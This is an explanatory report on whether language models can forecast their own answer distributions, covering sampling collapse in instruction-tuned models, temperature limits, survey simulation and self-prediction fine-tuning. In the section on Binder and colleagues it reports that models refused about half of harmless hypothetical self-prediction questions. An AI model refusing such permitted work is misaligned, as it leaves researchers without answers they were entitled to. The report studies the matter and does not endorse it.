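# Whether language models can predict their own output distributions

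## Three distributions to compare: intended, actual and self-forecast

A language model generates text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. If someone asks it the same question in two hundred separate conversations, each possible answer comes back with some frequency. Those frequencies matter to researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and to anyone who has a model choose among actions according to fixed probabilities. If a model could predict its own frequencies, its users could learn how it behaves without sampling it many times. The prediction might also help the model correct itself when its mix of answers differs from the one it should produce.

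Three distributions are easy to confuse. The *intended distribution*, or mixed strategy, is the set of probabilities the model is meant to aim for, whether specified in the prompt or chosen by the model. The *actual distribution* is the model's probability of giving each answer to a fixed prompt at fixed settings. The *self-forecast* is the model's prediction of the actual distribution, made without seeing samples from it.

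In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report a case where the actual distribution differed from both the intended one and the one the model described. They tested gpt-4o, an instruction-tuned model, which means that after its initial training on text, its developer trained it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. In each of 200 separate calls, they told it to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It answered A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70/30.

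### From a prompt to an answer

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the generating procedure as a single equation. The model receives the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000. Layers of learned arithmetic turn the tokens into a *hidden state*, a list of some thousands of numbers, and a last learned step turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

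$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the *sampling temperature*, a number the user chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If A has probability 0.70 and B has 0.30 at temperature 1, the split sharpens to about 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and flattens to about 60/40 at temperature 2. Changing the temperature never changes which option is more likely, so it can't correct a model that favors the wrong one. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Heads will remain more likely than tails at every temperature. Even when the order is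 right, the gap can be far too wide. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 between the two highest logits on some of their targets. They calculate that a gap of 14 would need a temperature near 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but the interface they used only goes up to 2.

Most answers can come in many wordings. "A", "Option A" and "I'll go with A" all count as A. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it, and the probability of an answer is the sum over every response that states it. Arabi and colleagues write this as

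$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

where $\varphi$ is a parser, a rule that reads the answer $x$ off the response $y$. If the bare "A" has probability 0.60, "Option A" has 0.08, "I'll go with A" has 0.02, and nothing else states A, then the model answers A 70% of the time. Someone who looked only at the bare "A" would report 60%. Some responses state no valid answer, and Arabi and colleagues count those as a separate outcome with an intended probability of zero.

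When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (a *chain of thought*), the probability of each answer is a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have written. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, so researchers estimate the actual distribution by asking the model the same question many times in separate contexts and counting its answers.

### Execution error and forecast error

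The *execution error* is the difference between the intended and the actual distribution, and the *forecast error* is the difference between the self-forecast and the actual distribution. The table shows both for the 70/30 example, with two self-reports that a model might give. Both are measured as *total variation distance* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so the execution error is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

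| | A | B | TV from the actual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual distribution | 1.00 | 0.00 | |
| Intended distribution | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 (execution error) |
| Self-report of "70%" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 (forecast error) |
| Self-report of "100%" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 (forecast error) |

A report of "70%" shows that the model has understood its instructions. It matches the mix the prompt requested but is wrong as a forecast of how often the model will say A. Only "100%" is a correct self-forecast, and to give it the model must know that it always says A when given this instruction, which the prompt does not state. The execution error is 0.30 whichever report the model gives.

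A test of self-forecasting therefore needs a model whose actual outputs differ from the intended distribution. If the model did answer A in 70% of calls, "70%" would match both the intended and the actual distribution, and a model that just copied the number from the prompt would get a perfect score. For the same reason, gpt-4o's accurate description of the 70/30 mix is not evidence of self-knowledge. Jang and colleagues scored the description against the target, and an accurate forecast of the 200 answers would have been quite different.

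Many experiments have no intended distribution. For example, researchers may pose a moral dilemma to find out how often the model picks each side. There is no execution error in this case, but the forecast error is still well defined.

### Answer frequency and confidence in the truth

A model that writes "I'm 70% sure it is Paris" makes a claim about the world without specifying how often it would answer Paris, which may well be every time. *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper by Wagner and Abend (2026), bases much of its argument on this difference between confidence and answer frequency. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A predictor that always says heads is right 70% of the time, while one that randomly says heads 70% of the time and tails 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To maximize accuracy, the predictor should therefore always answer "heads",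 but its confidence in that answer should be 70%.

Their other example is a birth date. One model states the date, and another gives the same date but adds that it is unsure. If neither has a better guess, both should give that date every time. The hedge concerns only the chance that the date is wrong. Several earlier papers had treated a mismatch between a model's stated confidence in an answer and its probability of giving that answer as a fault in the model. Wagner and Abend call that a category error. In their view, a model could be perfectly calibrated (right in about 70% of the cases where it claims 70% confidence) and still be very bad at forecasting its own answers.

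They recommend getting probabilities by asking the model to write them down (*second-order prediction*) instead of reading them off the logits. They extend the advice to requests such as "choose a random number", where the model could state the probabilities directly. The stated probabilities are an intended distribution, and they are a correct self-forecast only if the model's later answers follow them.

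Wagner and Abend also suggest that training on questions and answers pushes models towards always giving the single best response. That may partly explain why gpt-4o sticks to A, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 70/30 instruction has no best response. As Arabi and colleagues point out, any outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw.

### Reasons for and against expecting self-knowledge

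The main reason for optimism is that the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) compute both the answer and the forecast, so whatever makes gpt-4o answer A is still in place when someone asks it for a prediction. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) hypothesise in *Looking Inward* that a model might work out its answer internally and report a property of the result. For a one-token answer, the model even computes the whole actual distribution as a list of numbers just before the draw. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) build on this idea to define introspection in *Me, Myself, and π*. They write π for the model's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to its next words given any text, and call a model introspective with respect to a function $f$ if it can compute $f$ of its own policy accurately and directly, without writing out any reasoning. In the running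 example, $f$ is the probability of A.

But the model's later input does not include these probabilities. After the draw, the text contains the same "A" whether its probability was 0.70 or 1.00.

Within a conversation, however, the visible text is not the only channel, because a model stores internal states from earlier tokens and draws on them when it processes later ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the stored states for the first turn of a conversation, removed the intervention, and then asked the model whether anyone had planted one. The wording of the first turn was fixed in advance, so the text gave no clue. When the prompt explained how detection might work, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one. Without the explanation, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. So some information about earlier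 states does reach the output, but how much depends heavily on the prompt. A model making a forecast in a separate conversation has no stored states from the answer to draw on.

The sampling temperature is set outside the model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, note that a model has no direct access to the temperature and can only infer it from the text in its context, which is largely its own output. They describe conversations in which Google's Gemini correctly inferred whether its temperature was high or low, and they count this as a minimal form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test on four other models and varied the style of the sentence each model had to write. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after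 writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. Their accuracy was no better than chance, or than that of other models given the same sentence.

Song and colleagues compare the Gemini case to a patient who learns of a fever by reading the thermometer, which anyone in the room could do. They would keep the word introspection for a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any equally cheap process open to an outsider, and they call this requirement *privileged self-access*. For self-forecasts the temperature matters because the same logits can give 84/16 or 60/40. A model that forecast perfectly from its logits would still have to guess the setting. (With a logit gap of 14 the guess hardly matters, since B stays below 0.1% even at temperature 2.)

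The forecast also has its own prompt. Instructing the model to answer A with probability 0.70 leads to different hidden states than asking how often it would answer A, and the computation that produces the forecast may not include the one that produces the answer.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, raise a further difficulty for rates that cover many situations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. A property of one response is present in the forward pass (a single run of the network) that produces it, but a rate across situations isn't present in any single forward pass. The weights determine that rate, but finding it would require running the model through the situations. Blandfort and Pawar add that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This is their interpretation of their results,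 and they leave open whether a model could read broader tendencies off its activations. If they are right, the argument from shared weights is strongest for one-token answers to a fixed prompt and much weaker for rates over varied situations.

### Measuring the errors

TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which measures how badly one distribution predicts draws from another:

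$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the actual distribution and $q$ is the forecast. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, forecasts of 41/59 and 99/1 are both off by 0.29 in TV. The KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.17 for the first forecast and 0.78 for the second, because the second gives a 1% chance to an answer that the model gives 30% of the time. A forecast of 100/0 has an infinite KL divergence. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the model always answers A and forecasts 70/30, the KL divergence is 0.36, but it is infinite if the two distributions are swapped.

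Both measures depend on an estimate of the actual distribution, which is poor when the sample is small. For $n$ independent samples, the standard error of an answer's measured frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the answer's true probability. The error is largest when $p$ is 50%.

| Answers sampled | Standard error near 50% | Average TV of a perfect 50/50 sampler | Chance that a perfect 70/30 sampler gives only A |
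|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.03 | about 1 in 10³¹ |

A measured frequency of 50% in ten samples is compatible with a true frequency of 30% or 70%, so ten samples cannot confirm or refute most forecasts in the middle of the range. Chance cannot explain gpt-4o's run of 200 As, however. Even a perfect sampler shows some TV in a finite sample, so Arabi and colleagues subtract the average TV for such a sampler and report the excess. Blandfort and Pawar score forecasts by their correlation with measured rates. For each case, they calculate a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measurements.

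### Controls

A forecast can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. Suppose a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, and researchers ask it, for each sequence, whether its answer would be even or odd. It can score 80% by always saying "even". Binder and colleagues use this example to introduce their baseline, a predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer, and they count any self-prediction that fails to beat it as a failure. For forecasts of whole distributions, the natural equivalent is a predictor that gives the same average distribution for every question.

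A model that beats that baseline may still do no better than any competent reader of the prompt could. *Cross-prediction* tests for this by having a different model forecast the target's behaviour. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the outside model on as many examples of the target's behaviour as the target itself received. If the target still predicts itself better, neither the prompt nor those examples explain its lead. Naphade and colleagues ran the comparison without fine-tuning, which avoids teaching the models the task but leaves the outside models with no examples of the target's behaviour. A lead over them is therefore weaker evidence of privileged access, since it might come from facts about the target that an outside model could have learned from examples.

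Blandfort and Pawar's *generic-subject control* gives the same model the same information but asks what "capable AI agents in general" would do instead of what "you" would do. If answers to the generic question predict the model's behaviour equally well, the self-report gives no evidence that the model is using more than a general theory of how AI systems behave.

Published research has found that instruction-tuned models collapse to one answer. In the running example, a model trained on that research could forecast "100% A" for itself because it would forecast the same for any instruction-tuned model. The forecast would be correct and might be useful, but it would not draw on anything specific to that model. The control compares the question about "you" with the question about AI agents in general. If every model always answers A, both questions have the same right answer, so the control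 can only detect self-knowledge in behaviour where the target differs from its peers.

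## Models that can state a 70/30 mix but give one answer

The 70/30 result for gpt-4o is one of several. Jang and colleagues wrote seven target distributions into prompts and made 200 separate calls for each at temperature 1, asking for a single answer per call.

| Target in the prompt | Answers over 200 calls | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time | 0.30 |
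| 5 70%, 4 30% | 5 every time | 0.30 |
| 1 50%, 5 50%, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| Three options at 50/30/20 | 98/2/1 (rounded) | 0.48 |
| Five options at 40/30/15/10/5 | the first option every time | 0.60 |
| Equal chances for 1 to 5 | one number in 94% of calls | 0.74 |

The model got the first target right, but that target involves no mixing. On every other target, it gave the same answer in at least 94% of the 200 responses. In the fourth row, it never gave 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it ignored the instruction to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5.

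With no probabilities in the prompt, gpt-4o also answered A in all 200 calls, so the 70/30 row might only show a habit of saying A. To check this, Jang and colleagues swapped the numbers, asking for A 30% of the time and B 70%. The model then answered B in all 200 calls, so the numbers do affect its answer. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model treats the numbers as identifying one correct option.

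### Why raising the temperature doesn't help

At temperature $\tau$, the odds between the two most likely answers are $\exp(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their logits. To produce odds of $p_1$ to $p_2$, the temperature therefore has to be

$$\tau = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(p_1/p_2)}$$

For the 70/30 target, this formula gives a temperature of about 17, using a logit gap of 14.75 and ln(0.70/0.30) of about 0.85. At temperature 1, the same gap gives B a probability of about 1 in 2.5 million, so a run of 200 As is the expected result.

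Other targets would need even higher temperatures. For the 40/30/15/10/5 split, the gap was over 16, and because the top two target probabilities are so close, the temperature would have to be at least 56. No finite temperature would produce a 50/50 split, since any gap leaves one option ahead. Temperatures this high would also raise the probability of every other token in the vocabulary, most of which aren't answers to the question.

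The instruction to mix also widened the gap between A and B, which was 6.50 without it. On the five-way target, the top two options were tied until the prompt asked for 40% and 30%, when the gap between them rose above 16.

### Writing out a sampling procedure

One natural fix is to have the model follow a sampling algorithm in its chain of thought. For a 70/30 target, it writes a random number between 0 and 1, then answers A if the number is below 0.70 and B otherwise. Jang and colleagues tried this with gpt-4o. Across 200 runs, the numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, with an average of 0.46. The model applied the rule correctly in every run, but it always answered A because none of its numbers reached 0.70. On two of the five-way targets, its answer matched the rule in only 38% and 20% of runs.

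The same weakness appears when the prompt sets no target distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they asked for one from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97%. When they ruled out 42, it complied but gave 37 in 52% of calls.

To forecast its answers under this procedure, a model would have to account for which "random" numbers it tends to write, because the rule alone would only give a forecast of 70/30.

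### Describing the target in a single call

Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on a second set of targets: equal chances for 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer per call. The plain version had an average TV of 0.52 from the target. The average was 0.50 with twenty example draws added, 0.48 with the written algorithm, between 0.47 and 0.52 with prompts that told the model about its bias, and 0.43, the lowest, with silent step-by-step reasoning.

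With the other two prompts, the model gave the whole distribution at once, either as percentages or as a list of 20 draws. Both had an average TV of 0.03. To score the percentages, Jang and colleagues used an outside program to draw 200 samples from them and compared those samples with the target. Even exact percentages would score above zero this way, and 0.03 is no more than chance would produce.

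The lists don't behave like twenty independent draws, even though they look more like sampling than the separate calls do. Across ten calls, the items came out in almost the same order each time, and the coin lists alternated heads and tails. The model seems to be arranging the items to match the target proportions. It can do this in a list because its earlier entries are in its context, whereas a separate call has no record of the other 199. The errors at different list lengths also fit this reading. With a list of one, the error on the 70/30 target was again 0.30, and with a list of two it fell to 0.06.

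Jang and colleagues call the contrast between 0.03 and 0.52 a split between what the model knows and what it does. In this report's terms, the model can state the intended distribution but has a large execution error.

### Base models and other model families

Instruction tuning makes the error worse. In three families of models with 7–8 billion parameters, the average TV was about 0.20 for the base models (trained on text only) and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. The base models also failed on the uneven five-way targets, however. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error rose at each of three stages of further training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

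Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five more instruction-tuned models. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer.

| Model | 70/30 target | 50/50 target (1 or 5) | Favorite integer from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 100% | 100% | 42 (78%) |
| gpt-5.4 | 77% | 65% | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 95% | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 95% | 53 (89%) |
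| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 78% | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 79% | 1 (33%) |

All five models could produce a list of 20 answers in roughly the right proportions, with a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.05 on every target. Their single answers had a TV above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target. gpt-5.4 was a partial exception. It came fairly close on 70/30 and used 59 of the 100 integers, but it gave one option 94.5% of the time on the 50/30/20 target, so it isn't a reliable sampler either. I would be cautious about inferring a trend from one model, and Jang and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of model generation.

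According to Arabi and colleagues, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch in frontier models and gives more evidence that post-training moves samples away from the requested distribution.

### A small model that favors the wrong side of the coin

On the 70/30 target, gpt-4o picks the likelier option. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that Arabi and colleagues studied, doesn't reliably do that, so not every instruction-tuned model collapses onto the likeliest option. It gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt asked for 0.5%, an execution error of 0.673. Always answering tails would have given an error of only 0.005. The model was far more random than it should have been, and its draws on binomial and Poisson targets (two standard distributions over whole numbers) were also much too spread out.

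When Arabi and colleagues asked the same model to identify the target, it gave the right name and parameters for 90% to 100% of targets on five of six common types of distribution. The task was fairly easy, though. One prompt described repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551, then asked for the distribution's name and parameter. The model could copy the 0.551 from the prompt and only had to supply the word "geometric".

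The model did badly at the harder task of writing out the probability of each outcome. Arabi and colleagues asked it to list five outcomes with their probabilities for each of 100 targets from five less common types. The lists they could read had a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.71 from the target, about as bad as the model's draws. This may be partly because five outcomes can't cover a target that has many more. Still, the claim that a model can state the distribution is weaker for this model than for gpt-4o.

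Larger untrained models were no better on those 100 targets. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had a median excess TV (the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show) of 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the 1.5B model. Size helped on simpler prompts that listed a probability for each of a few options. When the options were answers to an opinion question, Llama 3.1 8B had an excess TV of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the 1.5B model.

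Arabi and colleagues then trained the small model to sample better. At each step, the model draws 64 answers to the same prompt. An answer gets a positive reward if it is rarer among the other 63 than the target requires, and a negative reward if it is too common. The size of the reward depends on how large the mismatch is. For the 0.5% coin, each "heads" would at first get a large negative reward, because about two thirds of the other draws are also heads.

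After about an hour of training on one GPU, the probability of heads was 0.041, still eight times the target, but the execution error had fallen from 0.67 to 0.04. Excluding one type of distribution that Arabi and colleagues report separately, the median excess TV fell from 0.48 to 0.10 for targets used in training and to 0.16 for new parameter values. For the five types of distribution not used in training, it fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by no more than their noise.

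So training can reduce the execution error by changing the probabilities themselves, which no choice of temperature could do here. In a separate run on opinion questions and draws from an urn, part of the improvement carried over to prompts that left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country.

### Human survey answers

The gap also appears when the target is a human population and the prompt doesn't state the probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or Republicans had answered multiple-choice questions. They tried three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading its next-token probabilities for the answer letters, having it write 30 simulated answers in a row, and having it write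 percentages.

GPT-4's percentages had an average TV of 0.23 from the human answers, compared with 0.28 for its sequences of 30 answers and 0.55 for its next-token probabilities. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.36, which is better than the next-token probabilities. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the percentages and the sequences the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. Part of that gap may be sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an average TV of 0.115. Sampling noise can't explain the 0.55, because the next-token probabilities were read directly from the model.

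Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o, in separate calls, to answer each of 100 US opinion survey questions as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey answers. Asking for the population's percentages in a single call gave a closer match, with a distance of 0.22.

The model answered some combinations of simulated person and question 50 times each, as a test of how much each person's answers varied. In 57% of these combinations, it gave the same answer every time. That would be realistic for one person with a settled opinion, but the six attributes describe a whole group of real people who disagree with each other, and the model gives all of them one opinion.

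Jang and colleagues drew new simulated people from the actual respondents to each question, in case the original ones didn't resemble those who took the surveys. The total variation distance (TV) was 0.48, no better than before. The percentages also beat the simulated answers on the 25 questions where the percentages were least accurate, with a TV of 0.34 versus 0.49, so their advantage isn't limited to questions where they closely match public opinion.

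More recently, *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to a personality test. General-purpose models tended to underestimate the diversity of human responses, even though they predicted the average better than models trained on behavioral data. I think this is weaker evidence of collapse than 200 identical answers, because *BehaviorBench* builds each simulated population from predictions about individual people. A model that sensibly predicts the most likely response for each person will produce a population that is too uniform.

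### The order of the options

A model that almost always gives the same answer to a prompt may give a different one when the options are reordered. Jang and colleagues used this to spread out the simulated survey answers. For each call, they randomized the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the description of the person appeared in the prompt. The total variation distance (TV) between the simulated and real answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls.

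Jang and colleagues varied one feature at a time on a subset of 13 questions. Changing only the order lowered the total variation distance from 0.48 to 0.42, and changing only the phrasing had about the same effect. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. They don't know why order has so much influence on an otherwise nearly fixed answer.

This makes a self-forecast harder to define. Each output distribution is specific to one exact prompt, so "how often would you agree with this statement?" has no single right answer if the model agrees every time in one order and rarely in another. The forecast has to be for a specified order or for the average over several orders, and researchers have to measure whichever one they asked for.

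### None of these experiments asked for a self-forecast

Eight of Jang and colleagues' ten prompts asked gpt-4o for a draw, and the other two asked for the target distribution. None asked it how often it would answer A over 200 calls. Arabi and colleagues asked for the name and parameters of the target distribution. Meister and colleagues used three methods, all meant to elicit the distribution of a given coin or of a human group's opinions. None of the twelve tasks in BehaviorBench has a model predict its own choices.

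The prompt already contained the answer for the artificial targets. The survey results are more impressive because the model had to supply the percentages itself, but it drew them from knowledge about the American public, not about its own outputs.

Jang and colleagues' data allow a rough check of how accurate those descriptions would have been as self-forecasts. For two small open models, they compared the percentages each model gave for the public with the pooled answers it gave as simulated respondents. The TV was 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so either model's description of the public would have been a badly wrong forecast of its own answers. When the order and phrasing were varied, the TV fell to 0.29 and 0.38. These results don't show that the models can't predict their own answers, since nobody asked them to. A model that always answers A could predict this correctly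 and still be unable to vary its answers.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could show gpt-4o the 70/30 instruction, ask how often it would answer A over 200 separate calls, and compare its reply with the actual rate of 100%. The favorite numbers might make a better test because they differ between models. A model that relied on general knowledge about AI systems might well guess 42, which would be right for gpt-4o but wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered 47 every time.

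Arabi and colleagues' trained model would be a poor subject for this kind of test because its answers are now close to the target, so it could forecast them accurately by copying the target from the prompt. Copying "0.5% heads" would have given a forecast error of 0.67 before training, but gives only 0.04 after it.

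## Models fine-tuned to predict their own answers

The tests in this area start from the work of Binder and colleagues, who asked models to predict their own answers. They note that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already trained models to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly, and had found mixed but generally positive signs that a model does this better for itself than for another model. Binder and colleagues instead asked models to predict what they would say, whether or not it was right. They released the paper in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The main accuracy figures are the same in both versions.

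### Asking for a property of the answer

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their own answers. For example, one prompt asks for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, the model sees that prompt as a quotation and has to give the second character of the response it would have written. If its response to the plain prompt is "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". A model that just answered the quoted prompt would write "Togo" and be wrong. If the model were asked only "What would you say if someone asked you this?", it could get the right answer that way without predicting anything.

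Other questions asked whether the answer would be an even number, one of two named options, or the more wealth-seeking choice. Some asked for the first word of the answer, which is a weaker test than asking for the second character. When the answer is a single word, such as a country or an animal, its first word is the whole answer, so the model can predict it just by answering the original question.

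The models had to predict without a chain of thought, because otherwise a model could write "Lion" and then read off the second letter. To get the correct answers to compare the predictions with, Binder and colleagues ran the plain prompts at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token.

### Training on 30,000 examples

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property of that model's own answer. They took the prompts from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries, lists of colours, dilemmas about wealth, dilemmas about power, and science exam questions. They tested the models on six other datasets, including lists of animals, story sentences and a different set of exam questions. The properties stayed the same, so a model that had to predict the second character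 of an animal's name had already been trained to do the same for countries.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Before training, the models did about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. They also refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong prediction. Some of the improvement after training may therefore come from learning to answer at all rather than from self-knowledge.

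The averages also combine very different questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.8% on the second character of its answer, but only from 7.4% to 8.8% on the third word. On whether its choice would fit a described ethical stance, where random guessing would be right half the time, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.8%.

### Training another model on the same examples

For the cross-prediction control, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B. Llama's own training had slightly changed its answers, so they took the examples for GPT-4o from the trained Llama, the version GPT-4o would have to predict.

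GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for Llama itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o itself. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so a difference in general skill at the task can't explain both results. GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models did, which Binder and colleagues attribute to its weaker general abilities.

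More training data didn't close the gap between a model's accuracy in predicting itself and another model's accuracy in predicting it. In a run with varying amounts of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The wording of the prompts didn't explain the gap either. The cross-training prompts said "you" even though the right answers came from a different model, which might have lowered accuracy. But when Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below the 48.6% that GPT-4 reached in predicting itself.

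### Predicting how often each answer comes up

The accuracies above cover only the most likely answer to each prompt. To predict its own output distribution, a model must also predict how likely its other answers are. The paper's calibration experiment is the part most relevant to this.

Binder and colleagues explain calibration with a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is therefore "a" 70% of the time, from "cat" and "bat", and "e" 30% of the time. If researchers ask the model 20 times, in separate contexts, what the second character would be, a well-calibrated model predicts "a" about 14 times and "e" about 6 times. A model that always predicts the most likely character answers "a" all 20 times. Those predictions would all be scored as correct at temperature 0, but they overstate the frequency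 of "a" by 30 percentage points.

For each of 1,000 prompts, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 times at temperature 1 to estimate how often the model's answers had each property and how often it predicted that property. They then sorted the properties into bins by actual frequency and compared the average actual and predicted frequencies in each bin. The *mean absolute deviation* is the average absolute difference across bins.

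The paper highlights figures for Llama 70B predicting the second character of its answers on lists of animals, a dataset it had not seen in training. The deviation was 23.0 percentage points without training, 21.3 with cross-prediction training (which paired Llama with GPT-4o), and 8.7 with training on its own answers.

The training examples recorded only the model's answer at temperature 0, not how often it gave each answer, so the label for the animal prompt would be "a" whether the model said "cat" 60% of the time or 99%. The improvement in the spread of predictions must therefore have come from something other than the labels. Binder and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model draws on information about itself.

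The result was less consistent for other properties, as their figures for mean absolute deviation show:

| Model and property | Untrained | Cross-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, one of the named options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 70B, first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
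| Llama 70B, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B, one of the named options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

Self-training gave the lowest deviation for GPT-4o on all four properties. For Llama, it made no real difference on ethical stance, where cross-training did better, and very little difference on the named options. Llama's best result, 3.1, was for the first word, where the loophole applies to one-word answers.

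Errors within a bin can also cancel, so the forecast for a typical prompt can be off by more than a deviation of 8.7 suggests. For example, suppose the second character is "a" 70% of the time on each of two prompts, and the model predicts "a" 100% of the time on one and 40% on the other. The average prediction is 70%, so the deviation is zero, but the total variation distance is 0.30 for each prompt. The measure therefore shows that predicted frequencies rise and fall with actual ones on average, which is weaker than forecasting each prompt well.

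Binder and colleagues also report that the models were calibrated for their second and third most common answers. On the second-character task, the deviations for these answers were 3.4 to 4.5 points, compared with 12.3 for Llama's most common answer and 22.1 for GPT-4o's. But a third most common answer can't occur more than a third of the time, so there is less room to be wrong about it.

### Repeated guesses and stated percentages

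Each prediction in this experiment named a single outcome, such as one character, and the researchers obtained the forecast by counting predictions. No model stated a probability such as "70%". Predictions can match a set of frequencies even if the predictor doesn't know them. Suppose someone answers "heads or tails?" by secretly tossing a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over many questions, their answers will match the coin's frequencies, but they may not know what those frequencies are.

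The comparison understates what the model does a little. When the model predicts the character, the software makes a single draw from the probabilities the network assigns to the possible characters, without first drawing an animal. For "a" to come up 70% of the time, the network has to combine the shares of "cat" and "bat" within one forward pass. The model therefore contains the forecast as a next-token probability, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can write that probability as a number. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do something similar when it estimates its own knowledge, by mapping the probability of its answer to words such as "I'm 80% confident". Training a model to write out a whole distribution over its answers may well work, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

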